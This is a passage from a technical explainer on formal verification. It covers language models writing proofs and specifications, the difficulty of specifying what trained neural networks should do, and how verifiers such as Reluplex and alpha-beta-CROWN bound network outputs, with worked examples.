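The second objection is stronger here, because somebody still has to read the specification. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) observes that people used to trust the word "verified" partly because proofs were hard to produce. The researchers behind seL4 had their reputations at stake, other experts reviewed their theorems, and people built further systems on top of the kernel. No such community can review everything that language models now prove. Keles wants people to name the properties they proved and the parts they trusted, instead of speaking of "formally verified software".

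In 2025, two companies announced a joint effort to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces short cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026) later explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the verification had established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

A proof's value is harder to judge when the language model also chooses the theorem. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, asked a model to formalise one of the company's code libraries, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but add that it doesn't settle whether the code is correct, because a proof only covers the formal model of the code and the specification that someone chose.

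Language models can help to write specifications, but it is difficult to measure how well they do it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested six models on 164 small programming tasks. In one task, the program has to sort the items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on in a list, and leave the others alone. A correct specification has three conditions:

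- The output contains the same items as the input.
- The items at all other positions are unchanged.
- The items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on are in ascending order.

For the list [5, 1, 2, 3], the correct output is [3, 1, 2, 5]. If the author forgets the first condition, [0, 1, 2, 0] is also allowed. A program that overwrites data with zeros could then have a valid proof.

A specification passed the test if a language model proved that it accepted every correct output, an average of 756 per task, and if none of ten wrong outputs could be proved acceptable. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 46 tasks, and the worst passed on two.

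These scores probably understate the models' ability to write specifications. A correct specification is counted as a failure if the model doing the proofs can't complete them, and even the best prover completed them for only 50 of the 164 specifications written by human experts. The newest models in the study also date from late 2025. The results are stronger evidence that specifications are hard to judge automatically than that models write them badly.

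Many programs have no agreed specification. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) explain that Python has a manual but no precise definition. In practice, Python is whatever the program CPython does. AI agents copied CPython's functions into Lean line by line and tested each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs. The proofs led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for errors that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. But a faithful copy includes the program's mistakes, so people must still decide which odd behaviour is wrong.

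Many serious errors are of this kind. A program may give one customer another customer's file without crashing, and a theorem that the program never crashes would still hold. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs and says they break implicit rules about how the software should work. Automated tools rarely detect them.

When language models write the proofs, people are spared work that took the seL4 team twenty person-years. They still have to state what to prove and describe the machine accurately. Both projects could draw on earlier work to state what to prove. Fuzz tests already checked that programs did not crash, and cryptographers had defined forward secrecy long before anyone verified libsignal. Keles doubts that anyone could do the same for a user interface, where correctness depends on taste and on what users want.

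## Why it is hard to say what a trained network should do

Programs and circuits usually have too many inputs to test them all, but people can still prove things about them. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tested a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years to finish.

A proof needs only eight cases. The circuit adds the way people do on paper, from right to left with a carry. At position i it takes one bit from each number, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the incoming carry cᵢ. It produces a bit of the sum, sᵢ, and the next carry. The designer built each position to obey one rule:

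aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 2cᵢ₊₁

Three bits have eight combinations, so a person can check this by hand. If A, B and S are the numbers formed by the last i bits of the two inputs and the output, the invariant is A + B = S + 2^i · cᵢ. It is true at the start, when A, B, S and the carry are all zero, and the rule keeps it true from one position to the next. After 64 positions, the output and the final carry together give the correct sum.

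An image classifier is a network that assigns a picture one of a fixed list of labels. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, there are about 10^362,507 possible pictures, vastly more than the number of possible inputs to the adder. The adder can be proved correct because its inputs fall into eight groups at each position, and one rule covers them all. Nobody knows a rule about pixels that builds up in the same way to "this picture contains a pedestrian", and this prevents a proof, rather than the number of pictures.

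### No definition and no sub-goals

Trained networks are hard to verify partly because it is hard to specify what they should do. Nobody has defined "pedestrian" in terms of pixels or "harmful reply" in terms of tokens. Bollig remarks that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we would probably not need a network to recognise one. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes the same point about stop signs, since a definition would have to cover the position, shape, angle and colour of every possible sign.

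A separate difficulty concerns the proof. The seL4 programmers wrote each function for a purpose, so the team could state that purpose, prove it, and rely on it when proving the next function. Nobody assigns a job like this to any group of a network's weights. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, conclude that the modular reasoning of proof assistants suits networks badly. The largest network they knew of that anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had a few hundred neurons. (A neuron computes one of the numbers in a layer's output.)

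Either difficulty can occur without the other. An obvious candidate specification for Bollig's second small network, the one with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, is that it should return the larger input to within 0.1, but its weights contain no steps from which to build a proof. In a hand-written filter for abusive messages, every line has a purpose, but nobody can state exactly which messages the filter should block.

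Specialised solvers handle the lack of sub-goals by treating the whole network as one large formula. The solvers still need a specification, so people look for properties they can state without defining the concept.

### Specifications that people do write

In 2018 Sanjit Seshia and colleagues published a catalogue of such properties, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*. Xie and colleagues call it the first comprehensive survey of the subject and count nine overlapping categories. These categories include robustness, monotonicity, fairness and semantic invariance, which requires the network to give the same answer after a change such as rotating an image.

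Local robustness is the property that a network's answer does not change within a stated distance of one given input. For a classifier f, a given input x₀ and a distance ε, it requires that for every input x,

if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x₀).

Here ‖x − x₀‖ is the distance between the two inputs, often measured as the largest change to any single number in the input. Interest in this property began when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make accurate networks give a different label. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

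Another kind of specification sets bounds on the outputs over a region of inputs:

if aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i, then cⱼ ≤ fⱼ(x) ≤ dⱼ for every j.

Here fⱼ(x) is the network's j-th output. This works well when each input has its own meaning, as in an aircraft collision-avoidance network that receives distances, angles and speeds.

Monotonicity requires that raising one input never lowers the output:

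if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and x and x′ agree everywhere else, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).

A bank might want a network that scores loan applications never to count a higher income against an applicant. Similarly, one common definition of fairness requires the network to treat two applicants alike if they differ only in a sensitive feature such as sex. A network can meet this requirement and still discriminate through another input correlated with the sensitive one, such as occupation.

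Equivalence requires two networks f and g to give nearly the same output:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the region.

Engineers who compress a network to fit a smaller device may want to prove that its outputs stay close to those of the original. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two networks take five inputs between 0 and 1 and their outputs may differ by at most 0.125.

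Some specifications come from physics. *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) extended verification to properties such as conservation of energy in a network's predictions of how a physical system will move.

Output bounds, monotonicity and conservation of energy are standards that people chose for the network. Local robustness requires only that the network's outputs agree on nearby inputs, and equivalence requires that its outputs match another network's. If the network labels a picture of a pedestrian as a lamp post, a proof of local robustness for that picture guarantees that the network will also label every nearby picture as a lamp post.

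### Why local robustness is only a stand-in

Alberti and colleagues explain that a full specification is often impractical or impossible for pictures and text, and that research has concentrated on local robustness because it remains well defined there. According to *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), nearly all existing work requires a network to answer consistently within a small neighbourhood of each chosen reference input.

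Each neighbourhood contains an enormous number of pictures but only a tiny fraction of all possible ones. Suppose each colour value in a 224 by 224 picture has 256 possible levels and may move up or down by at most one. The neighbourhood of one reference picture then contains up to 3^150,528 pictures, or about 10^71,820, and a single proof covers them all. Repeating the proof for a million reference pictures covers at most about 10^71,826 of the roughly 10^362,507 possible pictures. Most of the rest are noise that no camera will ever record, so leaving them out does no harm. But if a reference picture shows a street, a photograph of the same street taken a second later will usually be outside every neighbourhood too.

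Ideally, a specification would cover exactly the inputs that the network will receive in use. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. People therefore approximate it with small regions around the training examples.

Distance is also a poor measure of whether two pictures show the same thing. If the camera moves slightly, every edge shifts by a pixel or two and some pixels change from red to white, but the picture still shows a stop sign. If ε is large enough to allow such changes, requiring local robustness can force the network to make mistakes. Suppose two pictures of different things differ by at most 2ε in every colour value. The picture halfway between them is then within ε of both. A network that is locally robust at both pictures has to give each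 of them the same label as the halfway picture, so it must mislabel at least one of the two.

Small changes can also alter the true class in practice. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues studied invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the right answer changes but the network's answer does not. They altered pictures so that people saw a different class, while staying within the distance for which a network was provably robust. The proof correctly guaranteed that the network's answer would not change, so the network misclassified the altered pictures.

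Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that even identifying the properties worth verifying is harder for models that generate text or pictures. Robustness would have to mean that similar requests produce similar content, and someone would have to define "similar" for both. This is difficult for text because a single word such as "not" can reverse what a good reply would be.

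*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* proposes replacing neighbourhoods with activation patterns. A pattern records which neurons output a positive value and which output zero, and the specification requires the same label for every input that fits the pattern. The region of inputs that fit can extend well beyond a small neighbourhood. However, its shape depends on the network's weights, so the pattern does not independently describe what the network should recognise.

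### The embedding gap

Even when people can state a property exactly, they state it about the world, while a verifier works with lists of numbers. Daggitt and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting the two the embedding gap. Their example is a car that a small network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. The road extends 3 metres to either side of its centre line. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity. The car stays on the road if the network N satisfies this condition:

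if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |N(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

The term 2x − y is where the car would be after another step if it kept drifting at the same rate, so the network has to cancel the drift to within 1.25 metres. In the equations of motion, the car's old position and velocity cancel, and the next position is the sum of four errors: less than 1.25 from the network, at most 1 from the wind, at most 0.5 from the current reading, which counts twice, and at most 0.25 from the previous one. They add up to less than 3, so the car is still on the road. Its next sensor reading is then within 3.25 metres of the centre, as the condition requires, so the same argument applies to the next step, making this another proof by invariant.

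Networks learn better from inputs on a standard scale, so the software converts each reading x, in metres, to (x + 4)/8 before passing it to the network. Readings from −3.25 to 3.25 become numbers from 0.09375 to 0.90625. If u and v are the converted readings, the condition becomes |N(u, v) + 16u − 8v − 4| < 1.25. If an engineer gave the verifier the original condition, it would check a different property.

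A full proof therefore has three parts:

1. The network satisfies the condition on converted numbers.
2. Any network that does so also satisfies the condition in metres once the conversion is included.
3. Any controller that satisfies the condition in metres keeps the car on the road.

Solvers for networks are good at the first part and proof assistants at the third. Daggitt and colleagues argue that neither is well suited to the second. Here the conversion takes one line of algebra, but for a picture it may involve resizing the image and rescaling tens of thousands of numbers.

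### Languages for specifications

Most verifiers read specifications in a format called VNN-LIB, which expresses them as inequalities over a network's inputs and outputs. The network is in a separate file. As with other solvers, the user describes a violation of the property.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could refer to only one network, so it could not directly state that two networks are equivalent. It also had no formal definition, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that different solvers came to accept incompatible variants. The format was also verbose. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, local robustness for an image with 792 inputs takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

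Version 2.0, which Daggitt (2025) announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, removes several of these limits. A specification can now refer to several networks and to the values inside hidden layers. Users can state monotonicity by declaring the same network twice and comparing its outputs on two inputs. Roy and colleagues gave the language a precise meaning and checked its consistency in the proof assistant Agda. The format is still low-level, because each inequality refers to individual numbers. Specifying local robustness for a 224 by 224 colour picture takes an upper and a lower bound for each of the 150,528 inputs, or 301,056 bounds.

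Two higher-level languages generate such files. In Vehicle, the user writes the car's condition in metres and adds the conversion formula. The compiler then produces the version for the solver, a training objective that pushes the network towards meeting the condition, and a statement for a proof assistant. The user writes the property once instead of three times, and an engineer who knows nothing about networks can check it. At first Vehicle could export only to Agda. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, added Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra, and proved the car safe in all four.

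CAISAR focuses on connecting to many verifiers. Its users can load a data set and require a property to hold around every example in it, or feed the output of one network into another. Many solvers accept only a single network and simple inequalities, so CAISAR builds the extra arithmetic and networks into one larger network they can handle. It can pass the result to nine tools.

Both languages make it easier to state a property correctly and connect it to the rest of a system, but neither includes a definition of "pedestrian".

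### A specification for drug doses

The approach works best when the danger is already measured as a number. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) used Vehicle to verify a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that damages the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every twelve hours, the network chooses a dose based on the patient's current vancomycin concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

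In their model of the body, the concentration from a single dose rises to a peak and then falls, and the height of the peak is proportional to the dose. Let K be the peak per unit of drug for a given patient, c the current concentration, f(c) the dose the network chooses, and L the safe limit. The specification is

if 0 ≤ c ≤ L, then c + K · f(c) ≤ L.

Each dose has passed its peak by the time the next is given, so what remains of earlier doses can only fall. The total therefore stays at or below c + K · f(c), which is within the limit, and the condition is true again when the next dose is due. Sirman and colleagues proved in Rocq that this holds for any number of doses. The solver only had to check one inequality about the network, over all patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, with the other inputs in set ranges. That inequality contains constants such as K, so the solver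 has to repeat the check for a patient whose constants differ.

The result depends on a simplified model that treats the body as a single container. Rocq also accepts the solver's answer as an axiom, so a bug in the solver could invalidate the theorem. The specification covers only overdoses, so a network that never gave the drug would satisfy it. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats infections.

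### Letting a second network define the concept

Xie and colleagues propose a way to write specifications about things like stop signs. One trains a second network g to detect stop signs, and uses it in the specification of the network f that drives the car:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

This is a simple statement about the outputs of two networks, so existing solvers need only small changes to check it. Xie and colleagues built such a verifier and tried similar properties on traffic signs and handwritten digits. They shrank the traffic-sign images to 16 by 16 pixels to keep the problem manageable.

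*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to parts of objects. One of its specifications requires that any picture a classifier labels "truck" must show wheels more strongly than ears. A model trained on both pictures and text measures how strongly each is present.

A proof of the stop-sign property shows that f brakes whenever g detects a sign. If a branch hides half the sign and g misses it, f may drive on without violating the property. To rule this out, someone would have to prove that g detects every stop sign, which is the original problem.

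The specification can also be too strict because it applies to every possible picture, and g will probably answer "yes" to some meaningless patterns. If f does not brake for one of them, the property is false, even though the failure would not matter in practice. Xie and colleagues suggest adding an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct typical pictures. It reconstructs unusual pictures badly, so the specification can exclude any picture with a large reconstruction error. The remaining violations should be more realistic and more useful to engineers, but the set of pictures the specification covers then depends on a third network.

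The proposal has more merit as a form of redundancy. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different design, and suggest that regulators could supply reference networks. If f provably brakes whenever the reference network detects a stop sign, it can miss a real one only when the reference network does too. Road tests would have to measure how often that happens, because the proof contains no information about real signs.

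## How a bounded property of a network is checked

Once people have written down a property, such as a limit on an output, a verifier has to check it for every input in the region. The following network is small enough to check by hand:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

The example network f has one input, x, and two neurons, p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5). Its output is f(x) = p − q. The claim to be checked is that f(x) is never more than 0.6.

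The claim is true. If x is negative, both neurons output 0, so f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 0.5, p = x and q = 0, so f(x) = x. Above 0.5, f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The maximum is therefore 0.5.

A case-by-case proof covers every combination of active neurons (those with positive input) and inactive ones. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90, so verifiers start with faster methods that overestimate the range of possible outputs.

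### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it:

1. x is between −1 and 1, so p is between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.5 is between −1.5 and 0.5, so q is between 0 and 0.5.
3. p − q is at most the largest p minus the smallest q, so f(x) ≤ 1 − 0 = 1.

The bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim. The calculation treats p and q as independent, so it combines p = 1 with q = 0, even though p can be 1 only if x = 1 and q can be 0 only if x ≤ 0.5.

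A neuron computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b and outputs ReLU(z). If each xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the largest possible z uses uⱼ where the weight wⱼ is positive and lⱼ where it is negative. The smallest z uses the opposite bounds. If z lies between l and u, then ReLU(z) lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). The verifier repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output. This takes little more work than running the network, but it overestimates the ranges, and the overestimates grow with every layer.

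### Linear bounds

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If z lies between l and u, there are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0.
- If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z.
- If l < 0 < u, then αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α from 0 to 1.

A neuron in the last case is called unstable. The lines are a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every behaviour of the network and possibly some that the network cannot produce.

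Both neurons in the example are unstable. An upper bound on p − q needs the upper line for p and the lower line for q. For p, l = −1 and u = 1, so p ≤ 0.5x + 0.5. For q, a slope of 0.5 gives q ≥ 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.5x − 0.25. Therefore

f(x) ≤ (0.5x + 0.5) − (0.5x − 0.25) = 0.75.

The terms in x cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The bound is still above 0.6 because the upper line is too high. At x = 0.5 it allows p to be as large as 0.75, although p is 0.5.

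In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative one with its lower line. It then substitutes the formula for z in terms of the layer before, and repeats these steps until only the inputs remain:

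f(x) ≤ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c.

The right-hand side is largest when each input with a positive aᵢ is at its upper limit and each input with a negative aᵢ is at its lower limit. To construct the lines, the verifier needs l and u for every neuron, and it can find them by treating each neuron as the output of a smaller network.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method as CROWN. On one processor core, CROWN took about a minute to certify a distance from an input within which the answer of a network with over 10,000 neurons could not change.

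The method also works for other functions that can be bounded above and below by lines. For smooth curves, these lines can be tangents and chords. For products, if x ≥ l₁ and y ≥ l₂, then xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂, because (x − l₁)(y − l₂) cannot be negative. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use such bounds to verify formulas that combine a network with the equations of the machine it controls.

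### Adjustable slopes

The choice of α affects the result. If the slope for q is left open, the bound in the example becomes

f(x) ≤ (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α.

Its maximum over the region is 1 for α = 0, 0.75 for α = 0.5 and 1.5 for α = 1. All three bounds are correct. CROWN used a fixed rule, with slope 1 if u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For q, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so the slope is 0 and the bound is 1, no better than interval arithmetic.

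*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead adjusts the slopes step by step in whatever direction improves the final bound, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, so the search can stop at any time. For given values of l and u, the best slopes give the same bound as linear programming, a standard but much slower way to find the maximum under linear constraints. The method can also give a tighter bound than a linear program with fixed l and u, because it adjusts the slopes used to calculate those values too.

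In the example, no slope gives a bound below 0.75.

### Branch and bound

The next step is to split the problem into parts and bound each part separately. The upper line for p caused the trouble, so it makes sense to split on the sign of x:

- If −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, then p = 0. Since x − 0.5 is negative, q = 0 too, and f(x) = 0.
- If 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, then p = x exactly. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, q is still unstable, and slope 1 gives q ≥ x − 0.5. Therefore f(x) ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

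The larger of the two bounds is 0.5, which proves the claim.

Branch and bound generally keeps a list of unsettled parts, which at first contains only the whole region. The verifier takes a part from the list and computes a bound. If the bound proves the claim for that part, the verifier discards it. Otherwise, the verifier splits the part in two and puts both halves on the list. The claim is proved when the list is empty, and refuted if the verifier finds a counterexample first.

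A proof needs fewer parts when the bounds are tighter. Repeated halving needs ten parts to prove the claim about f with interval arithmetic, but two with linear bounds.

A verifier can split either the range of an input or the sign of a neuron's z. Splitting inputs works well for controllers with few inputs. Li and colleagues often choose the input with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), since it affects the linear bound most. For a picture with thousands of inputs, halving one input's range achieves little, so verifiers split neurons instead.

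Splitting neurons is also guaranteed to finish, because once every unstable neuron has been split, the network is linear on each part and a solver can check it exactly. Splitting inputs may go on forever. For example, the claim f(x) ≤ 0.5 is also true, but interval arithmetic cannot prove it, because on any part of width w to the right of 0.5 it gives a bound of 0.5 + w.

However, splitting neurons can create parts that contain no inputs. In the example, one combination has p inactive and q active, which requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. The formula for this part is f(x) = 0 − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 − x. If the verifier ignores the two conditions and takes the maximum over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, it gets 1.5. It can then neither prove the claim for this part nor split any further.

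Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem by adding the conditions to the bound. On this part, −x and x − 0.5 are both at least 0, so adding positive multiples of them keeps the bound correct:

f(x) ≤ 0.5 − x + β₁(−x) + β₂(x − 0.5).

With β₁ = β and β₂ = β + 1, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.5β. Since β can be as large as we like, the bound has no lower limit, which is possible only if the part is empty. On parts that contain inputs, the same multipliers tighten the bounds. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these multipliers is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

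### Encoding the whole network for a solver

Another approach is to describe the network exactly and leave the search to a general solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, encode each unstable neuron y = ReLU(z) with an extra variable a that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. The solver also receives the equations for the weights, the limits on the inputs, and, as usual, a description of a violation, which here is p − q > 0.6. The example has four combinations:

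| a for p | a for q | Possible inputs | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | x |
| 1 | 1 | x ≥ 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | none | – |

No combination gives more than 0.5, so the claim holds. If the claim had been f(x) ≤ 0.4, the solver could have returned x = 0.45 as a counterexample.

Solvers for such mixed-integer programs also use branch and bound to avoid trying every combination. They first let each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear relaxation whose maximum is 0.75 in the example. They then fix the variables at 0 or 1, one at a time. A stable neuron needs no binary variable, so Tjeng and colleagues first compute l and u with interval arithmetic and use slower linear programming only for neurons that still appear unstable.

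Assuming exact arithmetic, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Bound in the example | Sound | Complete | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | yes | no | proof or no answer |
| Linear bounds with the best slope | 0.75 | yes | no | proof or no answer |
| Branch and bound on neurons, with a check for empty parts | 0.5 | yes | yes, for ReLU networks | proof or counterexample |
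| Mixed-integer program | 0.5 | yes | yes, for ReLU networks | proof or counterexample |

In practice, users set a time limit, so the complete methods can also end without an answer.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Until 2017, verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) then checked networks with 300 hidden neurons. These were trained for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

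ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. The engineers trained 45 networks to replace the table, and these needed less than three megabytes in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. It has five inputs:

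- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The network scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can behave differently between the tested points.

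Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. Simplex starts with values that break some of the limits and corrects those values one at a time. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables that may temporarily not satisfy the ReLU function.

Suppose it searches the small example for an output of at least 0.4, starting with x, p and q all at 0. The output is too low, so it raises p to 0.4. Now p no longer equals ReLU(x), so it raises x to 0.4 as well. q is still correct at 0, so the search has found a solution without splitting anything.

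If the target is 0.6, raising p and x to 0.6 forces q up to 0.1. The output then drops to 0.5, so p has to rise again, and the repairs continue. After five repairs to the same neuron, Reluplex splits it into an active and an inactive case. It also keeps tightening the ranges of all variables, which often shows whether other neurons are active or inactive. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10 percent of the neurons was often enough to determine the state of the rest.

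General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight simple properties of two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per property. The best of the five solved three properties, while Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds.

They then checked ten properties that mattered for the system, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
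|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 without an answer | 110 hours |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
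| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

Reluplex also proved the other four properties. The slowest of these took 50 hours and about 550,000 splits for a single network, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 combinations.

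The violation Reluplex found in the last row was a real error, an input for which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already revealed a discrepancy of this kind, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the error was in the specification.

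People could write these specifications because every input is a physical quantity with a unit. "Straight ahead and approaching" translates into inequalities that require a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, a direction within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, an intruder heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder. The outputs are equally clear because people had defined the five pieces of advice before training a network. The table also provided a reference for the right answer.

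The proofs cover only single pieces of advice. Showing that aircraft following the advice will not collide also requires a model of how the aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that analysed the table version in this way.

### How alpha-beta-CROWN combines the methods

The leading verifier today is alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition again in 2026. It is named after the slopes α and the multipliers β. Li and colleagues describe its usual procedure:

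1. It searches for a counterexample. It starts from many inputs at once and repeatedly moves each in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. Any input that leaves the permitted region is moved back to the nearest point inside it.
2. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds for the whole region. Easy properties are proved at this stage.
3. If the bounds are too weak, it starts branch and bound and keeps looking for counterexamples in the smaller parts.

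The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

The tool is fast mainly because it uses graphics processors, which can perform the same calculation on many pieces of data at once. Computing linear bounds, like running a network, is mostly matrix multiplication, so the tool can bound tens of thousands of parts simultaneously. Linear programming is hard to parallelise in this way.

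Wang and colleagues measured the difference on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier, with a limit of one hour per property. A verifier based on linear programming examined about 1,000 parts per property, took 2,368 seconds on average, and ran out of time on 36 properties. Beta-CROWN used the same rule for choosing which neuron to split but computed each bound much faster. It examined about 510,000 parts per property, took 226 seconds on average, and ran out of time on six.

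In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list other techniques that the developers have since added. The tool adds cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that exclude some of the false behaviours a relaxation allows. It can split functions other than ReLU, and for small networks it can use a mixed-integer program that takes l and u from the optimised linear bounds.

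Another addition, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), uses linear bounds to shrink the parts themselves. In the example, slope 0 gives f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5, which is at most 0.6 whenever x ≤ 0.2, so the verifier can discard those inputs and keep only 0.2 ≤ x ≤ 1. On that range p = x, and slope 1 for q gives the bound 0.5, which proves the claim without any split. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that this can more than halve the running time for some proofs that a control system is stable.

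Other verifiers combine similar techniques differently. NeuralSAT records combinations of splits that lead to a contradiction so it can avoid them later. CORA encloses all possible values of a layer in a geometric shape called a zonotope and passes it forward through the network.

Anyone can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a result of "verified" usually requires trusting the verifier. When tools in the competition disagree about a property, the organisers therefore run the network on the proposed counterexample. If it does not violate the property, they side with the tool that reported a proof.

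## How large a network can be verified, and whether the result holds in use

Alpha-beta-CROWN, the leading verifier, can prove properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases), yet it runs out of time on many properties of networks two thousand times smaller. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The number of unstable neurons in the region being checked matters more.

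### The worst case

The 2017 Reluplex paper argued that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether some permitted input violates a property is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be quickly translated into it. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

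The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, the player has to make every clause on a list true, where a clause looks like "a or b or not c". Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with the entries x, y and z then becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z).

A clause is 1 if at least one of its three entries is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A network that adds up m such clauses outputs m exactly when all of them are true, so a fast verifier could be used to solve the puzzle of whether they can all be true at once.

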